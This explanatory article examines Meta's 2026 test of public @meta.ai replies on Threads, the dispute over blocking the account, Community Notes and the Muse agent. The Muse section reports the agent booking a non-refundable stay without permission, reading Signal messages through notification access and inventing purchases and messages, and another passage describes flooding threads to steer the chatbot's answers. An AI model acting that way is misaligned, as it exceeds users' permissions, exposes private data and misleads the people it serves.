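# Meta AI's public replies on Threads: the test of May 2026 and comparable AI accounts

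## Threads, Meta AI and chatbots that answer in public

Threads is a social network for short public posts and replies. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched it in 2023 as a rival to X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before. In May 2026 Meta began testing a feature on Threads that X already had. A user tags, or mentions, an AI account by writing its name with an @ sign in a post or reply, and a chatbot answers publicly in the same conversation. On Threads the account is @meta.ai and the chatbot is Meta AI, the company's general assistant. On X the chatbot is Grok, from Musk's company xAI.

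Connor Hayes heads Threads at Meta. The app reached 100 million sign-ups faster than ChatGPT did, according to *Threads, Meta’s ‘Twitter Killer,’ finds its people* (Tan, 2026), and it kept growing after Meta and its competitors had turned their attention to AI. It had 500 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026), and by August Meta was reporting more than 500 million.

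The main feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that Meta recommends. According to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, a description from March 2025, the system gathers everything that followed accounts have posted, plus a portion of the public posts from everyone else. It looks up signals about each post and about the viewer's recent behaviour. Then it ranks the posts by predicting whether the viewer will like, open, reply to or scroll past each one, and how long they will spend on it. One signal it uses to predict whether a viewer will reply is how often people have viewed the replies under a post in the past hour, including replies to replies. A lively argument can therefore help a post, and the replies under it, reach people who follow nobody involved. How much it helps is hard to say, because Meta lists the signals without their weights.

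Users have some control over this. They can hide a post, mute an account, or switch to a feed of only the accounts they follow, newest first. Since February 2026 they have also been able to tell the algorithm what they want more or less of by writing a post, a feature called Dear Algo. A private version, Your Algo, followed in June in the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Its requests last one, three or seven days.

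### Meta AI before May 2026

Meta AI had 500 million monthly users in September 2024 and more than a billion by mid-2025. Maginative's *Meta AI Hits 1 Billion Users* attributes the growth to Meta putting the chatbot in the search bars of Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people came across it while doing something else. Many of these users presumably never set out to talk to an AI.

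By the spring of 2026 Meta AI also had its own app and website, and it ran on the company's camera glasses. In April Meta moved the app and the website to Muse Spark, the model that now writes the replies on Threads, and over the following weeks it began extending the model to its other products. (The name invites confusion. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a separate product that September, a personal agent that fills in forms, books travel and makes purchases.)

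### How a chatbot answers a question about the news

Suppose a Threads post claims that a city's mayor resigned an hour ago, and a reader tags an AI account to ask whether this is true. Three things affect the answer, and any of them can make it wrong.

The first is the language model, the program that writes the text. It has learned from a vast amount of writing which words tend to follow which, and it uses those patterns to build its answer piece by piece. Its training stopped weeks or months before the question arrived, so it has no information about the past hour. On its own, it may write that it has no current information. It may also write that the mayor is still in office, because that was true when training stopped, or produce a false but plausible reason for the resignation. Its false sentences are as fluent as its true ones, so readers can't tell them apart by style. The Meta AI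 app, for example, launched in 2025 with an experimental voice mode, and Meta told users in a statement carried by 9to5Mac that the mode had no access to the web or to real-time information.

The operator's software also gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the person asking does not normally see. The operator might use it to tell the model to keep answers short, take a certain tone, trust some kinds of source over others or avoid certain subjects. An instruction to be brief can make the model leave out the one qualification that would have made an answer accurate. An instruction about which sources to distrust can bias answers on every subject those sources cover. Because every conversation starts with the same prompt, a careless edit changes all the account's answers at once.

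A chatbot can deal with recent events only through retrieval. When someone asks a question, the software searches the web, or the posts on a network, and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. Current material removes the worst of the first problem but brings in new ones. The search may turn up a joke or an article about a previous mayor's resignation, or it may miss the city's denial because it appeared two minutes ago. The model may also misread a good source, or cite it for a claim it does not support.

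Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes answers that draw on public posts from the company's own networks, such as what locals write about a place or what people are saying about a trending topic. This is a sensible way to find a restaurant, but a riskier way to check a rumour. The posts may all repeat the claim that the reader wants to check, and in the first hour of a rumour there may be little else to find.

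The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did the mayor flee?" assumes that the mayor fled, and a model that accepts this premise will search for reasons. A reader who sees a short, confident paragraph cannot easily tell whether the model made something up, followed a bad instruction or repeated a bad source.

### Private and public answers

Before the test on Threads, Meta AI's answers mostly went to the person who had asked or to the members of one chat. In the same sentence that announced the test on 12 May 2026, Meta also announced "side chats", a private feature that lets a member of a group conversation get an answer about the discussion without the others seeing it. Both features use the same model, but they differ in who sees the answer and therefore in the consequences of a mistake.

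In a private chat, the person reading the answer knows what they asked and why, can press for a source, and can drop the matter if the answer looks wrong. An error goes no further unless they pass it on. A public reply also reaches people who did not ask the question. Some find it through a recommendation, partway through an argument between strangers, and others see only a screenshot that leaves out the question and any correction posted below it. The reply also stays up as events change, so an answer that was right when posted can mislead people hours later.

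A user can tag an AI account under someone else's post, without asking the author, to ask whether the post is true or what kind of person would write it. The chatbot's verdict then appears in the author's own replies, in front of their followers. Meta met a related complaint on Instagram in the summer of 2026, when it let users apply AI editing to photos that other people had posted on public accounts, without requiring those people's explicit permission. Fortune (2026) reported outrage among Instagram users. Altering someone's photo does more to it than commenting does to a post, but both practices treat public posts as available to the AI, and many people who post publicly have not thought of their posts that way.

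Mistakes are also easier to correct and study when a chatbot answers in public. Other users can see a wrong answer on Threads and reply within minutes with a link to the facts, while nobody else sees one given in a private chat. Researchers can collect public replies by the thousand and count the errors, which they cannot do with private conversations. But the corrections may not reach the same people as the mistakes.

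In July 2026 Meta opened one-to-one chats with Meta AI to Threads users worldwide, while the public replies remained a test in five countries, The Next Web reported in *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026). Meta said people had wanted more context on posts without having to share the conversation publicly, according to Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*.

### Community Notes and the end of US fact-checking

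Readers in the US who doubted a post on Threads used to have another kind of help. From 2016 Meta worked with outside fact-checking organisations, whose journalists researched and rated doubtful claims. Meta labelled posts that were rated badly and often showed them to fewer people. On 7 January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second term began, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the US and replace it with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) justifies the change on the grounds that expert fact-checkers have their own political biases, which had affected what they chose to check and how. On 7 April 2025, Meta stopped adding new fact-check labels in the US and the first public notes appeared.

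According to *Community Notes*, Meta's guide to the system, a contributor picks a public post and writes up to 500 characters of context, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful or not helpful, and a contributor's ratings begin to count only after the tenth. Meta publishes the note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, so a note that appeals to only one political camp stays hidden however many votes it gets. Meta took the method from X, whose algorithm places raters along a single line of disagreement and selects notes with support from both ends. A published note can still disappear during its first two weeks if later ratings go against it. The author of the post cannot remove the note but can ask for a further review. Unlike the old labels, a note does not reduce the post's reach.

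How well Community Notes work is disputed, and the published figures do not settle the question. In September 2025 Meta reported that 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, of which about 6%, or roughly 900, had been good enough to publish. A year later it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) treats the 50,000 as published notes and compares them with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025.

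That comparison favors the labels because once fact-checkers had debunked a claim, Meta's software automatically labeled copies of it, so a modest number of fact-checks could yield millions of labels. Mündges considers this the most likely explanation for the gap and argues that every copy of a post needs its own note. Under Meta's current rules, however, a note can also go on identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree.

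Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, looked for notes on Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% for X's version of the system. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many US posts a day as fact-checkers used to label, and that its system is newer than X's. Indicator and Meta may both be right, because contributors could be adding context to more posts than fact-checkers did while missing many of the false claims that fact-checkers would have picked.

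Notes are also slow. Someone has to write one and enough people on both sides have to approve it, while a viral post usually gets most of its views in the first hours. A tagged chatbot answers without waiting for approval, which appeals to readers who want to know right away but means that other people haven't checked the answer. On X, AI contributors have begun to write notes too. Mündges cites a count by Indicator in which eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters still had to approve those notes before anyone else saw them.

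Meta has gone less far in replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes outside the US. On 9 September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. Users in the test countries can sign up as contributors, but the public sees no notes during the test and professional fact-checking continues. Meta has given no date for replacing it, according to an AFP report, *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), in the Buenos Aires Times. AFP has a stake in the outcome because Meta pays it for fact-checks in the region. Its news director, Phil Chetwynd, argued that the two systems should be used together because contributors need reliable reporting to cite.

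Meta had already asked its Oversight Board, which it funds to review its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out of an expansion of Community Notes. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board's March 2026 opinion, advised against introducing notes in countries at war or in crisis, and against starting the expansion in countries with repressive governments or a history of organised disinformation. The Board doubted that a system with long delays and few published notes could do much about harmful falsehoods. AFP summarised this as a warning that notes could not adequately replace fact-checkers abroad, which somewhat overstates the opinion. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, and Meta had not asked it to compare notes with fact-checking.

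Meta tested @meta.ai in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, of which only Argentina and Mexico are among the 16. As of September 2026, no users in these five countries could see Community Notes. Meta's rules allow notes on Meta's own posts, so contributors in the US could in principle correct a mistaken reply from @meta.ai, but only readers in the US would see the correction.

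## The test Meta began on Threads in May 2026

On 12 May 2026, Meta added an update to its April post about Muse Spark. After passages on voice conversations, shopping and smart glasses, Meta mentioned in half a sentence that it was testing "@meta.ai mentions in Threads posts and replies". It did not name the countries or explain how the feature worked in the update. Those details came from Meta's other statements that day and from the technology press.

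Meta called the feature an "early beta" and offered it first in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore, according to Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*. Users there needed a public account. In a statement carried by Social Media Today, Meta said they could tag @meta.ai in a post or reply and ask for things such as where to stream a film or the recipe for a dish they had seen on Threads. The answers would be text only for now, and anyone in the app could read them on the @meta.ai profile.

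The public-account condition makes sense because Threads shows a private account's posts only to followers the owner has approved, and a public answer to a private question would reveal part of it. But as Meta worded it, the condition applies to the person asking, not to the author of the post they ask about. The wording also doesn't require that author to live in a test country, so someone in Mexico could apparently summon the chatbot under a post by someone in Canada.

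Neither Meta's update nor the statements in Engadget and Social Media Today gave a reason for choosing these five countries. The chatbot has to handle Spanish, Arabic and Malay there as well as English, along with local news that gets little coverage in English-language sources.

Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot* reported later the same day that most Threads users could not use the feature, but all of them could see the account. Many found they could not block it, and that complaint soon drew more attention than anything else about the launch.

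Connor Hayes explained the test's purpose in a Threads post, writing that conversations there move fast and "a lot of people want to look things up before jumping in". Hayes said the test would start in a handful of countries and expand over time. Whatschat's *Meta AI Integration on Threads Sparks Debate* includes the post and credits Fast Company as its source. Gadget Review's *Meta’s Unblockable AI Bot Sparks User Revolt on Threads* quotes a press statement in which Meta spokesperson Christine Pai gave the same reason in nearly the same words.

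The design suits this purpose rather badly, because the tag is itself a public post. Someone who tags @meta.ai to look something up before joining a conversation has already joined it, and everyone in the thread can see that they had not heard of the minister or had missed the joke. A person who only wants to catch up would be better off with a private answer. A public tag is more useful for settling an argument in front of an audience or getting a laugh, and the account's introduction seemed to invite this by encouraging people to tag @meta.ai for "context, closure, or comedy", according to Whatschat. Jokes and facts then come from the same account in the same format, and a later reader may not know which the person wanted.

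Outside observers also saw a commercial purpose. MediaPost's *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users* said Threads was trying to recreate the excitement around live events that Twitter had made popular. EMARKETER's *Threads adds Meta AI replies*, a briefing for advertisers, took the feature as a sign that Meta wants Threads to compete with X as a place to find information. These explanations account for the public format better than Hayes's does, because a private answer adds nothing to anyone else's feed.

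The launch coverage gives little evidence of how well the chatbot worked. Engadget, Social Media Today and MediaPost relied on Meta's statements and users' reactions, and quoted none of the chatbot's answers. Neither they nor Meta's update reported how many people had tagged it. Engadget reported more than a million posts on Threads about "Users cannot block Meta AI", but that number measures the protest rather than how much people used the chatbot.

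### From a tag to a public reply

Meta has described how the process begins and ends but has said little about the steps in between. In the list below, "disclosed" marks what Meta has stated publicly, and "inferred" marks what this system probably does because similar systems generally do it.

1. Disclosed: a user with a public account in one of the five countries writes @meta.ai in a post or reply, usually with a question.

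2. Inferred: the Threads software detects the tag, as it would if the user had tagged a person, and sends a request to the Meta AI system. Since Meta limits the test by country and by type of account, the software presumably checks both first.

3. Partly disclosed: the system reads the conversation. Hayes called the feature a way to get context on a Threads conversation, and a question like "is this true?" means nothing without the post above it, so the system must read at least that post. How far up a long thread it reads is an open question, and so is whether it looks at pictures. Muse Spark can interpret images, so the model itself would not prevent it.

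4. Inferred: the system searches for current material. MediaPost reported that the feature was for trends, breaking stories and recommendations, so it needs retrieval. The software probably turns the question into search terms and looks through recent posts, the web or both. Meta's launch statements did not explain how it picks among the results.

5. Partly disclosed: Muse Spark writes the answer. Meta has named the model. The rest is inference: the model probably receives a system prompt, the conversation and the search results together, and the prompt probably tells it to be brief, because an ordinary Threads post holds only 500 characters.

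6. Inferred: a filter checks the draft. AI companies commonly run a second program that looks for threats, sexual material and other banned content before an answer goes out. Such filters do not usually check whether the answer is true.

7. Disclosed: @meta.ai posts the text as a public reply, which also appears on its profile.

Threads then presumably ranks the reply like any other, though Meta may treat its own account differently.

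Strangers can influence the third and fourth steps. In a private chat, the person asking controls most of what the model reads, but anyone can add to a public thread before someone tags @meta.ai. A group that wants the chatbot to confirm a false story could fill the thread with it, or post it widely enough for the search to pick it up. Engadget raised this worry at launch, noting that X had blamed manipulation by users for some of Grok's worst incidents, but that Meta had generally been more careful with its chatbot than X.

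Businesses have an innocent version of the same incentive. EMARKETER suggested that brands that stay active on Meta's platforms may appear more often in Meta AI's answers, because they give it more posts to draw on. It advised marketers to make their posts clear and specific enough for AI systems to use. If this works for brands, the same kind of posting would presumably make a rumour more likely to appear in Meta AI's answers too.

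The chatbot's replies are also public posts. Unless the search excludes them, the chatbot could find an earlier reply from @meta.ai and treat it as support for a new one. Two people who asked about the same false claim an hour apart would then get matching answers, and the second might look better supported even though its only support was the first. Meta could easily exclude the account's posts from the search, but it would be much harder to exclude posts by people who repeat what the account wrote.

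### Meta's World Cup example

One of the questions Meta suggested at launch was "why are people talking about the World Cup this month?" In mid-May 2026 the answer was roughly that the men's football World Cup would start on 11 June in Mexico, Canada and the United States. To answer, the system has to work out several things that the question leaves out.

The system first needs today's date. A language model has no clock, so operators usually put the date in the system prompt. Without it, the model might rely on its training and describe an earlier tournament, such as the one Argentina won in Qatar in 2022. The system also has to work out which World Cup the user means, because cricket, rugby and other sports have them too. Recent posts should make that clear, since in May 2026 most of them would have been about football.

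"People" is harder to interpret, because it could mean the people in this thread, Threads users in general or those in the user's own country. People in Mexico might be complaining about ticket prices, while those in Argentina might be arguing about who should be in the squad. A search that used only the most popular posts in the world would give users in both countries the same answer, which might not suit either group.

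Then the system has to explain why people are talking. Posts show what people are saying but often not what prompted it. If a false rumour about a star player's injury is going around, it would be wrong to reply that people are talking about the World Cup because the player is injured. An accurate reply would say that people are sharing an unconfirmed report of an injury, but a short answer may leave out the few words that make this clear.

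The answer "The tournament starts next month", which was correct in May, would also be out of date by June. Someone reading it then could work this out by checking the date on the post. Giving the date of the opening match avoids the problem, so a good system prompt would ask for dates instead of phrases like "next month".

In Meta's example, the user wants to know what others are discussing, and a mistake about football would do little harm. Engadget observed that nearly every viral post on X seems to attract someone asking Grok whether it is true. Meta's launch statements described no rule against asking @meta.ai to fact-check posts, and people who know Grok would naturally try it.

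### Side chats

Meta began testing side chats on the same day. A member of a group chat opens one by tapping the Meta AI icon. Engadget reported that the private answer appears in a separate chat with Meta AI, and it named WhatsApp among the apps in the test.

If someone in a family WhatsApp group says that the government will tax money sent from abroad, a cousin who doubts it can check in a side chat before deciding whether to bring it up. On Threads, tagging Meta AI under the same claim would challenge the author in front of strangers before anyone knew whether the claim was wrong.

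Side chats fit Hayes's stated purpose better than public tags do, since they let people look something up before they join in. They also make it less awkward to ask a basic question. However, the rest of the group cannot see the summary a member receives in a side chat, so they cannot correct it. Opening a side chat also lets Meta's system process at least some of the messages that other members wrote for a small group, whereas people on Threads had chosen to post in public.

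### Direct messages and the test after July

On 27 July, Meta opened direct messages with Meta AI to Threads users worldwide. Users can send it a post, image, link or video and ask follow-up questions. Engadget noted that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp already had a similar feature. Users in the US still could not tag @meta.ai under a post, but they could now forward the post to Meta AI and ask whether it was true without the exchange appearing in the author's replies.

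Meta said it made the change because people wanted context without having to share their conversations publicly. This was in effect an admission that the May design did not suit everyone who wanted to look something up, but it does not show that the public replies had failed. Meta may have planned both versions from the start, and a company reveals little by attributing a new feature to user requests.

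The direct messages were also not part of the argument over the public account. The Next Web called them the less controversial half of Meta's plan, because nobody has to message a chatbot, whereas the replies appear among other people's posts whether or not a reader wants them. That contrast is fair for readers, but it leaves out the people who wrote the posts. They have no say in either case over whether someone shows their words to Meta AI, although in a direct message its verdict at least isn't public.

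Eleven weeks after the launch, the public test was still running in the same five countries, as TuttoAndroid's *Meta AI sbarca nei DM di Threads* (2026) also reported, although Hayes had written that it would expand over time. In May anyone on Threads could see the @meta.ai account, but in July Engadget wrote that people in the five countries could both read its posts and tag it. Meta may have narrowed the account's visibility, or Engadget's wording may have been imprecise.

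It is unclear whether Meta expanded, changed or ended the public test between August and December 2026. Meta continued to develop its other AI features during that period, most prominently the Muse agent.

### The Muse agent

Muse, which Meta launched in the US in September 2026, runs on the same model as @meta.ai but does a very different job. It can work on a task for hours or days, continue after the user closes the app and return to the user when something changes. People talk to it in its own app or on WhatsApp. It can read their email if they allow it, and it connects to their Facebook and Instagram profiles for context, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026).

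An agent with that much access can do more damage than a wrong reply can, so Meta built in protections. Each person's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the person's data. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta (2026) promised that people would choose which apps Muse could connect to and how much access it had, and that Muse would check with them before sending an email or making a purchase. Hutchinson reports that Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, contributed to the design that keeps users' data separate.

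By mid-November people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reported for Reuters that some Meta employees had complained in internal posts about Muse reading encrypted messages, inventing purchases and sending them chats apparently meant for other people. The employees feared that it was mixing up accounts and exposing private data.

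Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of these posts, and *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) described several. Muse gave one employee the balances of two bank accounts during a chat about fishing weather. Another employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. When Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table, a third employee replied that this was "not my conversation". Muse reminded a fourth to answer her sister on Signal, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps.

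Meta called these isolated incidents and said that many were hallucinations, meaning things the model had made up, and that it had since fixed them. Hallucination could explain the invented purchases, and perhaps the coffee table. Reuters could not determine whether Muse had shown people other users' data or invented it.

Hallucination does not explain the Signal messages, because Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages again, working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects. The test worked on an Android phone and a Mac but failed on an iPhone. Muse did not have to break Signal's encryption, which protects messages in transit between devices, because it read the text after the device had decrypted it. On the Mac it used Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools, and on Android it used its permission to read notifications, which a Meta employee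 found was on by default. That default seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people would choose exactly how much access Muse had. If the employee described the Airbnb booking correctly, it broke the promise about purchases too.

Little of this applies directly to the public replies. Nothing Meta has disclosed about @meta.ai suggests that it can see anyone's bank balance or notifications, and a reply based only on public posts can't reveal a private message. But one explanation from inside Meta applies more widely. Early in November a member of the company's Superintelligence team, which builds its models, told colleagues that Muse's built-in prompts push it to engage users between sessions. Muse appeared to be inventing messages in response, and these tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and safety.

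If that is right, Meta's own instructions encouraged the false messages, which no user had asked for. @meta.ai does not need to start conversations to answer a tag, so it should not make this exact mistake, but it could make a related one. A chatbot told to provide context for every question might invent some when a search finds nothing, and on Threads the invented context would appear under somebody else's post.

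Meta continued to extend Muse after the reports. On 24 November, six days after the Reuters report, *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* (Bell, 2026) reported that Instagram would prompt people to use the agent to sort through their saved content. The next day, *Meta comienza a integrar su agente de IA Muse en los mensajes* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that Meta had begun adding the agent to Instagram's direct messages. Sorting saved posts serves only the person who saved them, so it is closer to the private chats on Threads than to the public replies.

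### What Meta does with people's questions

Meta says on a help page for its chatbot that it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve the AIs. If the AI cannot answer a query, Meta shares the person's messages with selected partners to get a better result, along with general information such as their region. This makes little difference to the privacy of someone who tags @meta.ai, since the question is already public. It matters more in direct messages and side chats, which people may think of as private because no other user can see them.

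Meta staff or contractors may also see some of what people share. When Meta added a live camera mode to the Meta AI app in May, Engadget cited a recent report that human moderators had been viewing recordings, some of them intimate, from the same feature on the company's smart glasses. That report was about video, not questions on Threads, but it is a reason not to assume that only a machine will read a private chat.

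The help page also warns that the AI's responses may be inaccurate and that people should not use them to make important decisions. This advice is sensible, but someone who sees an @meta.ai reply in an argument has probably never opened Meta's help pages, and may assume the answer is reliable because the account carries the company's name.

Advertising is the other use. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. A question to @meta.ai would seem to count as such a conversation, although Meta's May update did not mention advertising. Asking where to buy a jacket is probably a stronger sign of wanting one than liking a photo of it. Analysts at EMARKETER forecast that questions on Threads would improve ad targeting for this reason, by showing what people care about at that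 moment. Their forecast does not describe what Meta does with replies from the test.

Meta says its advertising systems do not receive people's conversations with the Muse agent or the data on their virtual machines, and that users can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. It also promised a version later in 2026 that would encrypt everything on the virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read it. These commitments do not extend to @meta.ai, although both it and the Muse agent run on Muse Spark.

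## The dispute over blocking the @meta.ai account

Blocking an account on Threads normally takes three taps and cuts contact in both directions. The blocked account can no longer see the blocker's posts or mention or message the blocker, and other people can't see its replies to those posts, according to Instagram's *Share fresh takes and connect through conversation with Threads*, which contains the network's help texts. On 12 May 2026, people found that none of this worked on @meta.ai.

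Everyone on Threads could see the account, not only people in the test countries, and many went to its profile to block it. Peters (2026) reported in *Meta won’t let you block its AI account on Threads*, for The Verge, that the profile menu lacked the block option other accounts have. Some users found the option but got an error when they pressed it. Others reported the account for spam, because a spam report usually ends with an offer to block, but later found that the block had not taken effect. Engadget's reporter also tried reporting the account for spam but never got the offer.

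Users left many angry replies under the account's first post and under posts by Connor Hayes and the main Threads account. MediaPost quoted several, including "We don't want you here," "Why can't I block you?" and one from a user who threatened to uninstall the app.

Meta probably prevented users from blocking the account on purpose. The errors suggest that Meta's servers rejected requests to block it, while the app still offered the option in a few places. If Meta had only forgotten to put the option in one menu, blocking through a spam report should still have worked. Meta did not call the problem a fault when reporters asked, and users still could not block the account eleven weeks later.

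### The trend and its million posts

Later on 12 May, "Users cannot block Meta AI" was the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts on the topic by Threads' own count. Gadget Review described these as "over one million protest posts", which goes further than the evidence. Such a count can include jokes, news items and defences of Meta as well as complaints, and one user can post many times. The figure therefore does not show how many people wanted to block the account.

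The trend then disappeared for at least some users. By the time Peters wrote about it, neither he nor Engadget's Karissa Bell could still see it. Meta had an obvious motive to remove a trend that embarrassed it, but trends also fade as people lose interest, and Threads may show different trends to different users. The cause remains unknown, and two reporters' observations aren't enough to establish it.

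### What each control does

Meta suggested three other controls to people who wanted to block the account. One is muting, which removes an account's posts and replies from a user's feed without sending that account a notification. Instagram's help page on muting mentions only the feed, so a muted account's replies may still appear when the user opens a conversation. The Next Web wrote in July that the chatbot's posts kept appearing in the feed for people who used the available controls. This contradicts the help page, but The Next Web did not describe a test of muting.

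The "Not interested" option is weaker. Meta's *User Control*, a guide updated in March 2026, says that pressing it on a recommended post gives the recommendation system feedback to take into account. The guide doesn't say that the account will stop appearing.

The third control lets the person who made a post choose "Hide for everyone" on a reply. According to Instagram's help page on hiding replies, the reply then moves to a covered section at the bottom of the thread, where only that person and the account that wrote the reply can see it. Taken literally, this rule would also hide the chatbot's answer from the person who asked for it, because @meta.ai wrote the reply.

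The table applies these rules to three people: someone who tags the chatbot, the author of the post they tag it under, and a bystander who reads the conversation. Meta doesn't let users block @meta.ai, so the first row shows what an ordinary Threads block would do.

| Control | Person who tags the chatbot | Author of the post | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (not available) | Would presumably lose the ability to use it, since it could no longer see their posts | Other people would not see its replies to the author's posts | Would no longer see the account, though others still would |
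| Mute | Removes its posts from their own feed, but others still see the answer they requested | Removes it from their own feed, but everyone else still sees its reply under the post | Removes it from their feed, though perhaps not from conversations they open |
| "Not interested" | May reduce recommendations of its posts | May reduce recommendations, but has no effect on replies under their post | May reduce recommendations, with no guarantee |
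| Hide a reply | Cannot hide an answer under someone else's post, and may lose sight of it if the author does | Hides the reply from others, but only after it has appeared | Cannot hide a reply, but does not see those the author has hidden |

People who like the chatbot hardly need these controls, since they can choose not to tag it. Bystanders who want to see less of it can mute it, and many will find that enough. But no control is guaranteed to hide it everywhere for bystanders who never want to see it.

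The biggest gap in the controls is that users can't prevent strangers from calling the chatbot into the replies to their posts. They have to notice each answer and hide it, by which time their followers may have read it or taken a screenshot. Deleting the post doesn't solve the problem either. According to Instagram's help text, replies remain when someone deletes the original post, so an @meta.ai answer could stay on the chatbot's profile.

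As a workaround, an author can let only the profiles they follow, or only the people they mention, reply to a post. This stops strangers from tagging the chatbot there, but it also stops them from replying at all. Making the whole profile private has a similar drawback.

A user can also try Hidden Words, which filters out posts and replies containing terms they choose. If the filter works on account names, adding "@meta.ai" should hide replies that tag the chatbot. But the chatbot's answer may not contain its own name, so it could still appear after the reply that prompted it is hidden.

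### Meta's defence

On the day of the launch, Meta spokesperson Christine Pai told The Verge that "users can manage their Meta AI experience during the test" and repeated Hayes's point about giving people context before they joined in. Anyone who wanted to see fewer of the chatbot's replies could mute or hide them, or use "Not interested".

The defence is fairly sound when judged against what Pai promised, which was that people could see fewer replies. The controls can do that. Someone in Canada who mutes @meta.ai may hardly notice it again while scrolling through the feed. Social Media Today treated muting and "Not interested" as the sort of opt-out that platforms increasingly have to include with AI tools.

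Pai did not explain why users could not block the account. Giving people context is a reason to offer the chatbot, but one reader could block it without stopping anyone else from using it. Running a test is also a weak reason to prevent blocking, since a company can learn something from how many people block a new feature.

Gadget Review objected that the alternatives only reduce what people see and do not stop the chatbot from answering under their posts. This is correct for people who write posts. Its prediction that Meta would extend the exemption to Facebook and Instagram was speculation. Many users also told Meta that muting was no substitute for blocking, according to Roya News' *Meta tests new feature on Threads amid user complaints* (2026). Their complaint was reasonable because a block also restricts what the other account can do, even where the two controls look alike in the feed.

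Meta may have a practical reason, which it has not mentioned, for preventing people from blocking @meta.ai. Ordinarily, blocking a Threads profile also blocks the Instagram account connected to it. If that applied to @meta.ai, someone who blocked it to keep it out of their Threads replies might also lose access to a Meta AI account on Instagram. But Meta sets these rules and could presumably make an exception, as it already had by disabling the block.

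On 27 July, Engadget and The Next Web reported that people still could not block the account. Two days later, *Користувачі Threads тепер можуть спілкуватися з Meta AI у своїх особистих повідомленнях* (Сизов, 2026) listed the same alternatives that Pai had offered in May and reported that Meta was considering feedback before making the public test more widely available. It is unclear whether Meta has since let people block the account.

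### Blocking an account that other people can summon

Suppose Ana posts about her divorce, and Ben, a stranger in Mexico, replies: "@meta.ai, who is at fault here?" The chatbot answers him in public. Ana can't block it as she could a human stranger who joined in uninvited. She can block Ben, which hides his reply from other people, but the next stranger can tag the chatbot again.

Even an ordinary block on @meta.ai might not solve Ana's problem. It would hide the account's replies to her posts, but the chatbot is replying to Ben, one level further down the thread. This is less of a problem with human accounts, because someone Ana has blocked can't find her post and so shouldn't normally reach the conversation below it. But anyone who tags the chatbot brings it into the conversation, and it has to read at least some of the thread to answer. To give Ana what she wants, Threads would have to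 check whether she had blocked the chatbot before letting it read her post. It could then tell Ben that the post's author does not allow Meta AI replies.

Such a block would also deprive Ben of his answer, along with any readers who wanted to see it. The harm would be greater if Ana's post were a false rumour about a vaccine, because she could use the block to keep the chatbot from correcting her in front of her followers. This is the best argument for limiting what authors can block, although Pai did not make it.

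Threads already lets authors avoid criticism this way, though, since they can block human critics, including doctors and journalists, and hide their replies. Authors cannot remove a Community Note, but a note appears only after people on both sides approve it. An answer from @meta.ai needs no such approval, so forcing one on an author is harder to justify. A reader who doubts Ana's claim can also ask Meta AI about it privately.

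A bystander's request is much simpler. If bystanders could remove @meta.ai from their own view everywhere on Threads, Ben would still get his answer and everyone else could still read it. The bystanders might sometimes see a question without its reply, but that already happens when people block human accounts. The need for context and the danger of authors escaping correction are not reasons to refuse this request.

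It is less clear whether blocking @meta.ai should also stop Meta AI from using a person's posts. When one user blocks another, Threads stops showing the blocked user the blocker's posts. Meta runs both Threads and the chatbot, so it has the posts even after a block, and Meta AI draws on public posts for some of its answers. People who blocked @meta.ai might reasonably expect Meta AI to stop using their posts. Unless Meta also applied the block to the chatbot's searches, Meta AI could keep using their posts after they stopped seeing the account. Muting the account or selecting "Not interested" does not prevent this either.

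### Whether its posts reach other countries

The July reports that the chatbot was posting in the five test countries may only describe where Meta was running the test. They don't necessarily mean that Meta had hidden the account elsewhere.

Users outside the test countries could also see Meta AI's replies. Meta's description of the feed mentions no country limit on the public posts it recommends, so a reply to someone in Argentina could appear in a feed in Spain, or when a reader there opens the conversation, unless Meta prevents it. Meta has not disclosed whether it does. People in the test countries probably see more of the chatbot because the people around them can tag it.

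### Instagram's AI profiles

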